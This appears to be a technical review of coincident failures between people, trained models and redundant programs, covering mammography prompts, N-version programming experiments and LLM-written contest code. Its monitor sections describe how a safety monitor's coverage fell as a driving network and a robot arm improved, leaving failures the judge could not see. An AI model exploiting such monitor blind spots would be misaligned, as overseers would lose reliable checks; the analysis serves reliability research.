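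Strigini and colleagues say that only a more detailed analysis of the data could settle the matter, perhaps with a larger trial than anyone can afford. Finer classes would help, but they could always contain further mixtures. A more direct method would be to show one randomly chosen group of readers the machine's actual output and another group the same films with the missing prompts added. Any difference between the groups must then come from the prompts.

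### Readers who adapt

The predictions also assume that readers respond to the new machine as they did to the old one. But readers may become less attentive as the machine improves, or better at spotting its mistakes as they get to know it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that several mechanisms can produce what looks like over-reliance, so training aimed at one may leave the others in place.

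Strigini and colleagues defend the model against the objection that this makes it useless and that only realistic trials can show how well a person and a machine work together. They reply that such trials may be infeasible, and that the model lets an analyst include whatever is known about how people's behaviour changes. An analyst can also use it to calculate how large a change would have to be to matter. For example, the upgrade for difficult cancers would bring no gain if readers' miss rate on easy cancers without a correct prompt rose from 18% to about 47%. If readers came to miss every cancer that the machine failed to mark, the system would miss 22.3% of cancers, more than before the upgrade.

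Strigini and colleagues give a reason to expect readers to adapt little to small improvements in the machine. Few screened women have cancer, and the machine misses few of those cancers, so readers may see too few failures to notice a change. At 60 cancers per 10,000 women, a reader who examines 5,000 women a year would see about three cancers missed by the old machine, compared with about two missed by the improved one. The argument is weaker for tasks in which people see the model fail every day.

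### Shared influences and separate advice

A person and a model can also lose conditional independence when neither sees the other's answer, just as two programs do when testers use the same test suite on both. Salako extends this argument to any influence two teams share, other than the case itself, if its form is not known in advance.

Suppose the staff's training and the model's labels both follow the same guideline, which has a 20% chance of being wrong about a certain kind of scan. If the guideline is wrong, the staff and the model each have a 50% chance of failing on such a scan. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Each then fails 18% of the time overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together 3.2% of the time. The true chance of a joint failure is 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 5.8%. Someone who knew whether the guideline was wrong would find no extra covariance on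 these scans, though if it was wrong, the scans would still be hard for both.

Salako's remedy is *decoupling*, which replaces a shared influence with two independent ones of the same kind. With two separately written guidelines, each having its own 20% chance of error, the probability that both parties fail falls to 3.2%, and neither becomes less accurate. Removing a shared influence without replacing it can make both less accurate. For example, two teams that stopped testing would no longer share their tests, but both programs would probably be worse.

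As with test suites, decoupling can never raise J if the two teams work in identical ways, but it might if they work differently. Salako proves that even then it can't raise J if the influence always helps or hinders both parties together. His example is an equipment prototype that arrives late and leaves both teams less time for testing. A fixed budget for staff training and model development could instead help one party and hinder the other, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. In *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) still describe which practices work best as an open question.

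The model's answer can be treated as a shared influence, which suggests a way to keep some of the benefit of advice. Under Salako's test, decoupling is possible if someone working on one channel can't tell from that channel alone whether an influence is shared. Prompts meet this condition because a reader can't tell whether they come from the model she is paired with or from another trained in the same way. Giving her the second model's prompts would leave p_H and p_M unchanged but remove the average of c(x) from J. In the mammography example, J would fall from 0.048 to 0.034.

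This figure is optimistic because it assumes that two such models share no weaknesses within a class, and models trained with different random seeds share many errors. The change also matters only if the first model can raise an alarm by itself. If the reader makes the final decision, the system still fails on 18.9% of cancers.

### Monitors of an improving component

Improving a model can change how well its monitor works even if the monitor stays the same. The improved model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be the ones the monitor is worst at catching.

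*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate program used laser range measurements to detect obstacles and brake in an emergency. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the same driving with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash, to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented.

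In default traffic, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth version crashed 0.29 times. But the monitor's *coverage*, the share of crashes it prevented, fell from 76% to 57%, so the crash rate with the monitor rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Averaged over all four traffic conditions, the fifth version had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor. Assuming unchanged coverage would have led to a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

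Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. They followed a single training run, and their car was still crashing every few kilometres when they stopped. The fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first, so training as a whole did not make the car more dangerous.

In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in coverage with a better result. A simulated robot arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a final picture whether the arm had succeeded. The arm sometimes failed by holding the cube above the tray floor. The gap under the cube was easy to see when the cube was above the tray's rim, but could be hidden from the camera when the cube was below it. In a separate test, the model wrongly accepted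 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it.

Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0% and left a larger share of the remaining hovering cubes below the rim. Retraining a model on the errors that staff flag can leave it with only the errors they can't see. The same kind of shift occurred here, even though the judge's verdicts played no part in training. The arm learned only from successes that the simulator had confirmed, so training did not reward it for fooling the judge.

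| | Failures without a monitor | Share the monitor misses | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, second version, extra vehicles | 0.69 per km | 25% | 0.173 per km |
| Car, fifth version, extra vehicles | 0.51 per km | 40% | 0.204 per km |
| Robot arm, untrained, hovering cubes | 15.9% of attempts | 31.1% | 5.0% of attempts |
| Robot arm, trained, hovering cubes | 1.8% of attempts | 50.0% | 0.9% of attempts |

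The share of failures the monitor missed rose by about 60% in both cases. The car became less safe because its own failure rate fell by only 26%, whereas the arm's hovering failures fell by 89%.

The robot result doesn't show that better performance alone caused the shift. When Guan and colleagues refitted the arm's settings to all of its attempts, good and bad, its success rate didn't improve, but the judge's miss rate still rose by 10.3 percentage points, more than half of the 18.9-point rise. The particular way the arm learned therefore accounts for much of the change. The 50% rate is also less certain than the overall fall in failures, because the trained arm produced only 175 hovering failures in 10,000 attempts.

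An improved model is sure to lower J with any monitor if it fails less often by itself than the old model and its monitor failed together, because J can never exceed the model's own failure rate. For the car with extra vehicles, the new model would have needed fewer than 0.173 crashes per kilometre without any monitor, about a third of the fifth version's rate. If the improvement is smaller, someone has to measure again how many of the new model's failures the monitor catches.

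## Experiments on large pools of programs

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of failure independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version without discussing it with the others. Every version first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each version because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. All 27 versions then processed the same million random cases, and a version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

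The 27 programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average failure probability was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the number of cases with joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

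Some pairs offered no protection. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all 323.

Similar mistakes did not always produce joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but these coincided on only eight cases. Other programmers checked only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

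### What pairs and triples gained

Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, reanalysed the results by pairing every Virginia program with every Irvine program. A single program failed on 702 cases per million on average, and both members of a pair failed on only 11. The *improvement ratio*, R, divides the first figure by the second:

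R = p / J

Here R is 64. It would have been about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently, but pairs failed together 30 times more often than independence predicts. The same data can therefore support the claims that a second program is very useful and that it is far less useful than engineers had assumed.

Joint failures were also spread unevenly across the pairs, which the average does not show. Two pairs produced more than a third of all joint failures, while 126 of the 162 pairs never failed together. In 72 of those 126, at least one program never failed at all. Popov and colleagues classify the other 54 as negatively correlated, but they caution that a million tests are too few to establish this for a particular pair. Two programs that fail independently, each 100 times in a million tests, would be expected to fail together only once in 100 such experiments.

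Littlewood and colleagues also report that 2-out-of-3 systems, which vote among three programs, were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, though some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The positive correlation that Littlewood and Miller report for this experiment is between difficulty functions, not between particular pairs of programs. Treating the two universities as two methods also gives a positive correlation. J is 0.0000109 and the product of the two average failure probabilities is 0.00000036, so the difficulty covariance is about 0.0000106. Littlewood and Miller's negative correlation came from the experiment with planted errors. They needed 13 programs written by one method and 29 by another to find it, and Littlewood and colleagues say no real project will ever have that many.

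Popov and colleagues show why such ratios can't be used to predict how other pairs will perform. Suppose a better process made both universities' programs 100 times more reliable. J would be about one in 10 million if R stayed at 64, but about one in a billion if J stayed at 30 times the independent value. No theory establishes which ratio, if either, should stay the same.

R is also a poor measure of the chance that a system will ever fail. In this experiment, the second program reduced the average failure probability by a factor of 64, but it reduced the probability of at least one failure over a very long life by a factor of only 3.5, from 78% to 22%. This is because even a pair that rarely fails will eventually fail if it handles enough cases.

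### The dispute

Algirdas Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had not followed N-version programming properly. They thought the student programmers' process was too casual, the acceptance tests too few and the task too small. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own six-program experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

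Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, so the account comes from one side of the dispute. Their best reply is that their critics counted identical faults instead of coincident failures. Many of the joint failures in the launch-interceptor programs came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. The published papers on the six programs contained no test of independence.

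On quality, Knight and Leveson compare their average failure probability of 0.07% with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they concede that his test cases may have been unusually hard. They also cite a NASA experiment that developed 20 programs by a method close to the one their critics recommended. A group that included Kelly analysed the results and again rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that three-program systems in the NASA experiment failed 30 times less often than single programs, but Bishop, using an estimate meant to avoid statistical bias, gives a factor of only 4.

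Joseph also objected that a three-program system has not failed when two of its programs are wrong in different ways, because no wrong answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Who is right depends on the application, since a train can stop when its computers disagree but an aircraft has to keep flying.

Bishop gives a more specific reason to think that the launch-interceptor task exaggerates dependence. Its specification contains many OR functions, which give a positive result if any of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error is visible only when all the others are false. Suppose this happens with probability P₀, and two programs get the condition wrong independently with probabilities a and b. Their visible failure probabilities are aP₀ and bP₀, and they fail together with probability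 abP₀. Dividing the joint probability by the product of the other two gives

abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀

If P₀ is 5%, the programs fail together 20 times as often as expected from their visible failure rates, even though their internal errors are independent, because the same inputs expose internal errors in both programs. Bishop calculates that this could multiply joint failures by 10 to 100 in the launch-interceptor task, so it might account for much of the 30-fold excess. This is still a case of Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty, but the difficulty comes from the structure of the task rather than from what programmers find hard.

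In an experiment on reactor software, he also found a mechanism with the opposite effect. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never be wrong on the same case.

Jones (2026) notes in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that the recent experiment on coding agents used Knight and Leveson's launch-interceptor specification. The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with about 10 times for the students' programs. The comparison is rough because these ratios also depend on the number of programs and their failure rates.

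### A more favourable result

Lyu later took part in an experiment that found far fewer joint failures. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reported on 34 programs written by teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong. The teams worked from an improved version of the NASA experiment's specification, for an instrument that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran each program on 100,000 random cases.

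Thirty programs never failed. The other four failed on 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 cases, and only two pairs ever failed together. Comparing the published counts with what independence would predict for the three less reliable programs gives a mixed picture:

| Versions | Failures together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 |

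There were 57 joint failures in total, compared with about 63 expected. One pair failed together three times as often as predicted, while versions 22 and 29 failed in different situations. Two programs drawn at random from the 34 would fail together about once in a million cases, compared with 1.4 failures in a thousand for a single program.

These numbers depend heavily on a few programs. Version 34 was involved in every joint failure, and without it there would have been none. Cai and colleagues describe it as the worst-designed version, with intermediate results typed in by hand to suit a particular test.

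The Hong Kong teams still made the same mistakes as one another. Before acceptance testing, 13 of the 34 programs had the same kind of fault in setting a display mode. Five kinds of shared fault had already appeared in the NASA experiment 17 years earlier. For example, four Hong Kong teams and eleven NASA teams forgot to cut sensor readings to 12 bits. The acceptance tests exposed faults like these, and the teams fixed them. Knight and Leveson deliberately avoided giving all their programs the same tests, so their experiment and the Hong Kong one partly measure different things. The Hong Kong result is good evidence for thorough testing and a mature specification, but the Hong Kong and NASA experiments also differed in team size, programming language and date, so the result can't show which change mattered most.

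### Contest programs

Meine van der Meulen and M. A. Revilla found a much larger supply of programs in an online programming contest, where tens of thousands of people had submitted solutions to the same problems. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, repeated this kind of analysis and added programs written by language models. They summarize the earlier work as showing that separately written contest programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that using two programming languages helps but does not guarantee independence.

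Almeida and colleagues used three of the contest's problems:

- *3n+1*: Starting from a whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until reaching 1. Find the longest such sequence for any starting number between i and j.
- *Factors and Factorials*: Break N! (the product of all whole numbers up to N) into prime factors and print how often each occurs.
- *Factovisors*: Decide whether n! is divisible by m.

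The problems 3n+1 and Factovisors had 5,000 test cases each, and Factors and Factorials had 99. The human programs dated from before language models came into common use. The model programs came from five commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, and nine whose weights anyone can download, which Almeida and colleagues call local models. They asked each model for programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal, usually at five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They discarded every program that failed all the tests, and kept only each person's first valid program in each language.

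| | Human programs kept | Without any failure | Model programs kept | Without any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 15,295 | 52% | 17,852 | 64% |
| Factors and Factorials | 2,840 | 74% | 6,385 | 19% |
| Factovisors | 935 | 59% | 16,263 | 36% |

The models did poorly on Factors and Factorials. Almeida and colleagues suspect that many programs failed because their output did not match the exact format the contest requires, so the poor results may have little to do with mathematics.

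### Reading the improvement ratio

If two programs with the same failure probability fail independently, then J = p² and

R = p / p² = 1/p

A gain therefore means little without p. A 50-fold gain is half of what independence would give for programs that fail once in 100 cases, but a tiny fraction of it for programs that fail once in a million.

To see how R changes as programs improve, Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable programs from each pool in stages. When the average failure probability of the model programs for 3n+1 had fallen to 10⁻⁷, R was about 11,500, compared with about 1,900 for human programs. If failures had been independent, R would have been 10 million, so two model programs failed together about 870 times more often than independence would imply.

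Even these figures need care. With 5,000 tests, an imperfect program fails on at least one case in 5,000, so a pool can average 10⁻⁷ only if nearly all its programs are perfect. Several of the reported gains are almost exactly the number of perfect programs:

| Pool | Programs without any failure | Reported R |
|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, models | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
| Factors and Factorials, people | 2,091 | 2,093 |
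| Factors and Factorials, models | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, people, C only | 896 | 897 |
| Factors and Factorials, models, C only | 383 | 384 |

This would happen if the calculation allowed a program to be paired with itself. Suppose a pool contains 1,205 perfect programs and one imperfect one. A pair fails only if the imperfect program is drawn twice. Once it has been drawn, the chance of drawing it again is 1/1,206, so R is 1,206 whatever the fault is. On this reading, people appear to do better than models on Factors and Factorials only because more of their programs were perfect. Almeida and colleagues advise caution about the most reliable pools, where one remaining type of fault can dominate the result.

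The problem is smaller in less heavily filtered pools. Pairing programs with themselves can't keep R below the number of programs in the pool, so it hardly affects a gain of 168 in a pool of about 8,000.

### One program by a person, one by a model

Almeida and colleagues then paired each human program with model programs:

| | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | Independence |
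|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, p = 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, p = 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

If all the pools in a row have the same p, Littlewood and Miller's inequality requires the mixed pairs to gain at least 320 for 3n+1 and 153 for Factovisors. The mixed pairs gained more than that. They also did better than either kind of unmixed pair, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

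Part of the mixed pairs' advantage may again come from programs being paired with themselves, which can't happen in a mixed pair. Removing these self-pairings would raise the figure for two human Factovisors programs from 212 to about 340, much closer to the mixed pairs' 407. For 3n+1, the figure for two model programs would rise from 3,345 to roughly 4,700. Mixed pairs would still have the highest figure in both rows, but by a smaller margin.

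Mixed pairs also came much closer to independence on 3n+1 than on Factovisors. They failed together 1.6 times as often as independence predicts on 3n+1, and about 250 times as often on Factovisors. In some of the 3n+1 pools, mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts, so their failures were negatively correlated.

Drawing two programs at random from a single pool of all the programs worked less well. On 3n+1 at p = 10⁻⁴, the gain was only 561 because many pairs contained two human programs.

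Pairing two model programs written in different languages could also be very effective. On 3n+1 at p = 5 × 10⁻⁵, pairing a C++ program with a Java program gave a gain of 44,378, where independence would give 20,000. The same combination gave human programs a gain of only 193. But models didn't always benefit more from a change of language. On Factovisors at p = 10⁻⁴, the C++ and Java combination gave human programs a gain of 817 and model programs a gain of 349. Many other combinations can't be compared, because one of the pools had no sufficiently reliable programs left. Models were especially bad at Pascal, and on 3n+1 about two-thirds of their Pascal programs failed every test.

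The largest gain in the study, and the least useful, came from pairing human programs with those of local models on 3n+1. At p = 10⁻⁵, R was more than 2.9 million, 29 times what independence would give. Almeida and colleagues call the figure deceptive and attribute almost all of the pair's reliability to the human program. Suppose a model's program fails on half of all cases and a person's on one in 100,000, independently. The pair then fails on one case in 200,000. That is a 100,000-fold gain over the model's program, but someone who already had the person's program would gain only a factor of 2 by adding the model's.

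At this extreme, R also depends on very few joint failures. With roughly 8,000 human and 6,000 local-model programs left, one pair that failed together on a single test would give an R in the low millions.

On Factovisors, pairing human programs with commercial models produced a larger gain than pairing them with local models (1,251 compared with 167 at p = 10⁻⁵).

### Which cases were hard

Almeida and colleagues called a test hard if more than 20% of a group's programs failed on it. On the 3n+1 problem, the same 3,725 of the 5,000 tests were hard for both human programs and local models' programs, but none was hard for commercial models' programs. On those tests, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of commercial models' programs.

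The tests combined every i from 1 to 100 with every j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of these combinations, which matches the number of hard cases. A program that counts upwards from i to j does nothing if i is larger. The hard cases are therefore probably all hard for the same reason, and the 5,000 tests behave more like two cases than 5,000.

This trap can't explain why mixed pairs did so well at p = 10⁻⁴. A program that falls into it fails three-quarters of the tests, so Almeida and colleagues would have removed it among the first. The gain of 6,342 must come from rarer faults in the programs that remained.

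On the other two problems, the hard tests differed in other ways. In Factors and Factorials, 98 of the 99 tests were hard for commercial models, while human programs failed on at most 20% of attempts for 95 of them. In Factovisors, nearly every test was hard for local models. Human programs had a moderate failure rate of 5–20% on most tests, and commercial models had a failure rate of 5% or less on most tests.

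Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made pairs of model programs more diverse, with gains of up to 3.5 on 3n+1 and 4.7 on Factovisors, but it also cut the number of valid Factovisors programs from 3,723 to 1,964. It had no effect on the gain from pairing a model's program with a human one, which stayed at about 2.3 on 3n+1, 8.2 on Factors and Factorials and 15.2 on Factovisors. These gains are far smaller than the gains in the thousands because the pools still contained unreliable programs.

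Almeida and colleagues infer that temperature doesn't bridge a fundamental gap between human and machine reasoning, but there is a simpler explanation. If R here compares the pair with the model's program alone, then 1/R is the rate at which human programs fail on the cases that the model's program gets wrong. This rate is 43% for 3n+1, 12% for Factors and Factorials and 7% for Factovisors. The 43% figure is the human failure rate on the 3,725 hard tests, and the other two are in the range of human failure rates where most tests for those problems fall. A higher temperature can make a model's programs fail more often without changing R, as long as it doesn't shift their failures towards tests that are easier or harder for people.

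### From programmers to people who judge cases

All three contest problems are short exercises with exact answers, unlike most industrial software. Every test counts equally, whereas in real use some cases are far more common than others. Solutions to these problems have been online for years, so the models may have seen them in training. That could make the models look more reliable than they would be on new problems, if they learned correct solutions, or make their failures overlap more with those of human programs, if they learned common human mistakes.

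The bigger difficulty in applying these experiments to a person who works alongside a model is that their human channel is a program that a person wrote earlier. A programmer has to foresee every kind of case, and the program repeats any oversight whenever that kind of case arises. Someone asked to find the longest sequence for starting numbers between 10 and 1 would hardly be confused by the order of the two numbers, yet more than 40% of the programmers seem to have failed to allow for it. But a program never gets tired or loses concentration, as a radiologist may at the end of a shift. A person's failures on individual cases could therefore overlap with a model's more or less than these programs' failures overlapped with each other.

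## Evidence from people working with computer advice

### What a study would need

To apply coincident-failure models to a person and a trained model, researchers need to know how often the two fail on the same cases, both when they work separately and when the person sees the model's answers. A study that measured both rates would start with cases drawn from the case profile and reference answers that depend on neither the staff nor the models, such as biopsy results. The researchers would train several models by the same process and run each one on every case. They would divide the staff at random into two groups. One group would judge the cases alone, and the other would see the answer of one model, chosen at random for each person and case.

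The group working alone gives θ_H(x), the share of people who fail on case x, and the models' answers give θ_M(x). The covariance of these shares across cases estimates the difficulty covariance, and the average of their product estimates J. One person per case is enough if there are many cases. Comparing the model with a second person requires the variance of θ_H, which takes at least two people per case to estimate. If everyone fails on every case with probability 0.2 and five people judge each case, the observed shares will vary by chance with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.032, although the true variance is zero. Counting how often two people fail on the same case avoids this error.

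The group that sees advice gives the two failure rates in the sequential model of Strigini and colleagues, P(Hf | Mf, x) and P(Hf | Ms, x), and the difference between them, t(x). Estimating both rates for the same scan requires several models, because a single fixed model is either right or wrong on that scan. If three models out of ten fail on it, some people will be assigned wrong advice and others right advice at random, so any systematic difference between their failure rates must come from the advice.

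| If a study lacks | It can still estimate | It cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | Failure rates after right and wrong advice | The difficulty covariance for separate work, or whether advice helps |
| People who see advice | J and the difficulty covariance for separate work | t(x), or how advice changes J |
| Several models | Results for the model tested | t(x) for a single case, or results for another training run |
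| Several people per case | J, averaged over cases | The variance of θ_H, and so how a second person would compare |
| An independent reference | How often people and models disagree | How often both are wrong |

Adding participants to a study can't make up for a shortage of model errors. If a model fails on 5% of 500 cases, only 25 cases show how people respond when it is wrong, no matter how many participants judge them.

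### Fifty readers and 180 mammograms

The closest attempt at this design is a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a tool that places prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram. Fifty readers each judged 180 mammograms twice, with and without prompts, in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer. The trial tested only one tool, and its organisers found no significant average effect on sensitivity or false alarms. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*.

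Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that this average concealed opposite effects. They measured each cancer's difficulty d as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without prompts, which is an estimate of θ_H(x). The average difficulty was 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers had d = 0 because every reader found them. They measured each reader's ability s as the share of cancers she recalled without prompts minus the share of healthy women she recalled. Someone who recalled women at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

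They then fitted a logistic regression for each condition. This predicts the log-odds of a correct recall, log(p / (1 − p)), from a sum of terms. They converted d and s to a log-odds scale as well, written d′ and s′, and allowed powers of each up to the cube and products of the two. A stepwise procedure added or removed one term at a time, keeping a term only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty for complexity. The resulting formulas were

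without prompts: log-odds = a₀ + a₁d′ + a₃d′³ + a₅s′² + a₇d′s′

with prompts: log-odds = b₀ + b₁d′ + b₇d′s′ + b₉d′s′²

The terms that multiply d′ by s′ let a cancer's difficulty matter more for some readers than for others. Subtracting the predicted probability of recall without prompts from the probability with prompts gives the estimated effect of prompts for any combination of reader and cancer. The largest significant gain over all cancers was for a reader of ability 0.51 and a cancer of difficulty 0.28, where the chance of recall rose from 66% to 75%. The largest loss was for a reader of ability 0.76 and a cancer of difficulty 0.50, where it fell from 74% to 51%.

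To check this against the readers' actual decisions, Povyakalo and colleagues split the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With prompts, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). These changes amount to an average of 0.7 more cancers recalled per reader in the larger group and about two fewer per reader among the six.

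These intervals overstate the certainty of the result, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the pattern, and they call the analysis exploratory. The six readers also qualified for their group by doing well without prompts, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. They recalled 40% of the difficult cancers without prompts and about 26% with them, while the other readers recalled 29% without prompts. A fall to the other readers' level would account for 11 points of the 14.5-point drop. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because ability, which also depends on false alarms, was not significantly correlated with sensitivity (p = 0.08). The finding is a good reason to test strong readers separately, but six readers and 15 cancers are too few to establish that prompts harm them.

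### How much of the overlap came from the prompts

The readings without prompts also show how often the readers and the tool failed on the same cancers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, counted 741 misses in 2,994 unaided decisions about cancers, a miss rate of 24.7%. The tool had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741 misses, so both failed in the other 427, and the joint failure rate is J = 427/2,994 = 14.3%. The tool missed 15 of the 60 cancers, or 25%. If the failures were independent, J would be 0.247 × 0.25 = 6.2%. The difference, about 8 percentage points, is the difficulty covariance.

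A rough calculation from the published distribution of difficulty suggests that two readers working apart would also have missed about 14% of the cancers together. So the tool's misses overlapped with a reader's about as much as a second reader's would have. (It was a much worse partner on healthy women, since it put prompts on most of their films.)

The choice of films contributed to the covariance. Twenty of the 60 were interval cancers, which the original screening had missed, and the tool missed 11 of those and 4 of the other 40. The covariance would be different in a screening service with a different mix of cancers, and might be different with another version of the tool.

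The 2005 article also counts the decisions that differed between the two conditions. On cancers that the tool missed, 89 decisions were right without prompts and wrong with them, while 73 changed the other way. On cancers that it marked, 113 changed for the worse and 147 for the better. Applying these changes to the unaided counts gives approximate failure rates for the sequential model:

| | Readers fail when the tool failed | Readers fail when the tool succeeded | J | p_H |
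|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prompts | 57% | 14% | 14.3% | 24.7% |
| With prompts | 59% | 12% | 14.8% | 24.1% |

With prompts, the readers' two failure rates were 47 points apart. A trial without the unaided readings would have had only this figure, which looks like heavy reliance on the tool. But the rates were already 43 points apart when the same readers had no prompts, so about nine-tenths of the gap reflects shared difficulty. (Another count in the 2013 article implies that the tool marked 41 cancers correctly instead of 45. That would narrow both gaps but leave their ratio almost unchanged.)

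The prompts probably had some influence. When readers changed a decision, the odds that the change was for the worse were 1.58 times as high for cancers the tool missed as for cancers it marked (p = 0.03). This test treats the 422 changed decisions as independent, but many involve the same readers and films, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The table doesn't give t(x) for any single cancer, because each film always carried the same prompts. It also can't show how much of the difficulty covariance would remain with a tool from another training run.

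### More cases on which the tool failed

Fifteen missed cancers are too few for a good estimate of how readers respond to the tool's failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled another 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty were cancers, and the tool had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers from the trial judged the films with prompts. Their failure rate on the 20 missed cancers was 61%, which estimates P(Hf | Mf). The rate was 79% when the tool had left the film unmarked and 47% when it had marked only the wrong places.

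Nineteen other readers judged the same films without prompts and failed on 43% of the 20 cancers. Experienced readers who looked at the films again, knowing where the cancers were, judged that six cancers in the set were probably invisible on a mammogram. When these six are excluded, the failure rates are 53% with prompts and 38% without them.

The prompts may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with prompts also missed more of the ten cancers that the tool had marked correctly (19% compared with 10%) and raised somewhat fewer false alarms, which is consistent with their being more reluctant to recall patients in general. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if the 9-point difference came from differences between the readers themselves, it could explain half of the 18-point difference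 on the cancers the tool missed.

An analyst can't estimate the difficulty covariance for screening from the 2004 study alone. Its organisers deliberately included many cancers that the tool had missed, which fixed p_M at 67% and largely determined J. The analyst would have to combine the 61% with a failure rate for the tool from another source, and assume that these 20 cancers resemble the ones the tool misses in practice.

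### Two suggestions from a language model

The mammography tool is more than twenty years old and marked places to look instead of giving answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied advice from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Their questions covered general knowledge, long texts and transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. They took the most common of 20 responses as the model's answer. At least three people recruited online answered each question without the model's advice. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, other participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

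These participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues regard this as over-reliance. Their accuracy figures, converted to failure rates, give a less clear picture:

| | People fail when the model is wrong (76 questions) | People fail when the model is right (46 questions) | J | p_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 81% | 57% | 50% | 72% |
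| With suggestions | 75% | 39% | 47% | 62% |

With suggestions, people's failure rate was 17 points lower when the model was right, a statistically significant difference. It was also 5 points lower when the model was wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Most people who adopted a wrong suggestion would presumably have been wrong anyway, since 81% of unaided answers to the questions the model got wrong were also incorrect. The adoption rates therefore don't show that advice made people worse at catching the model's errors. Suggestions widened the gap between people's failure rates when the model was wrong and when it was right from 24 to 36 points, so two-thirds of the final gap existed without them.

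The 75% is also only an approximation to P(Hf | Mf), because the model counts as wrong when the most common of the 20 responses is wrong, whereas participants saw two candidate answers, one of which could be right. When the model was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion still answered correctly 22% of the time, and those who rejected it did only slightly better, at 29%.

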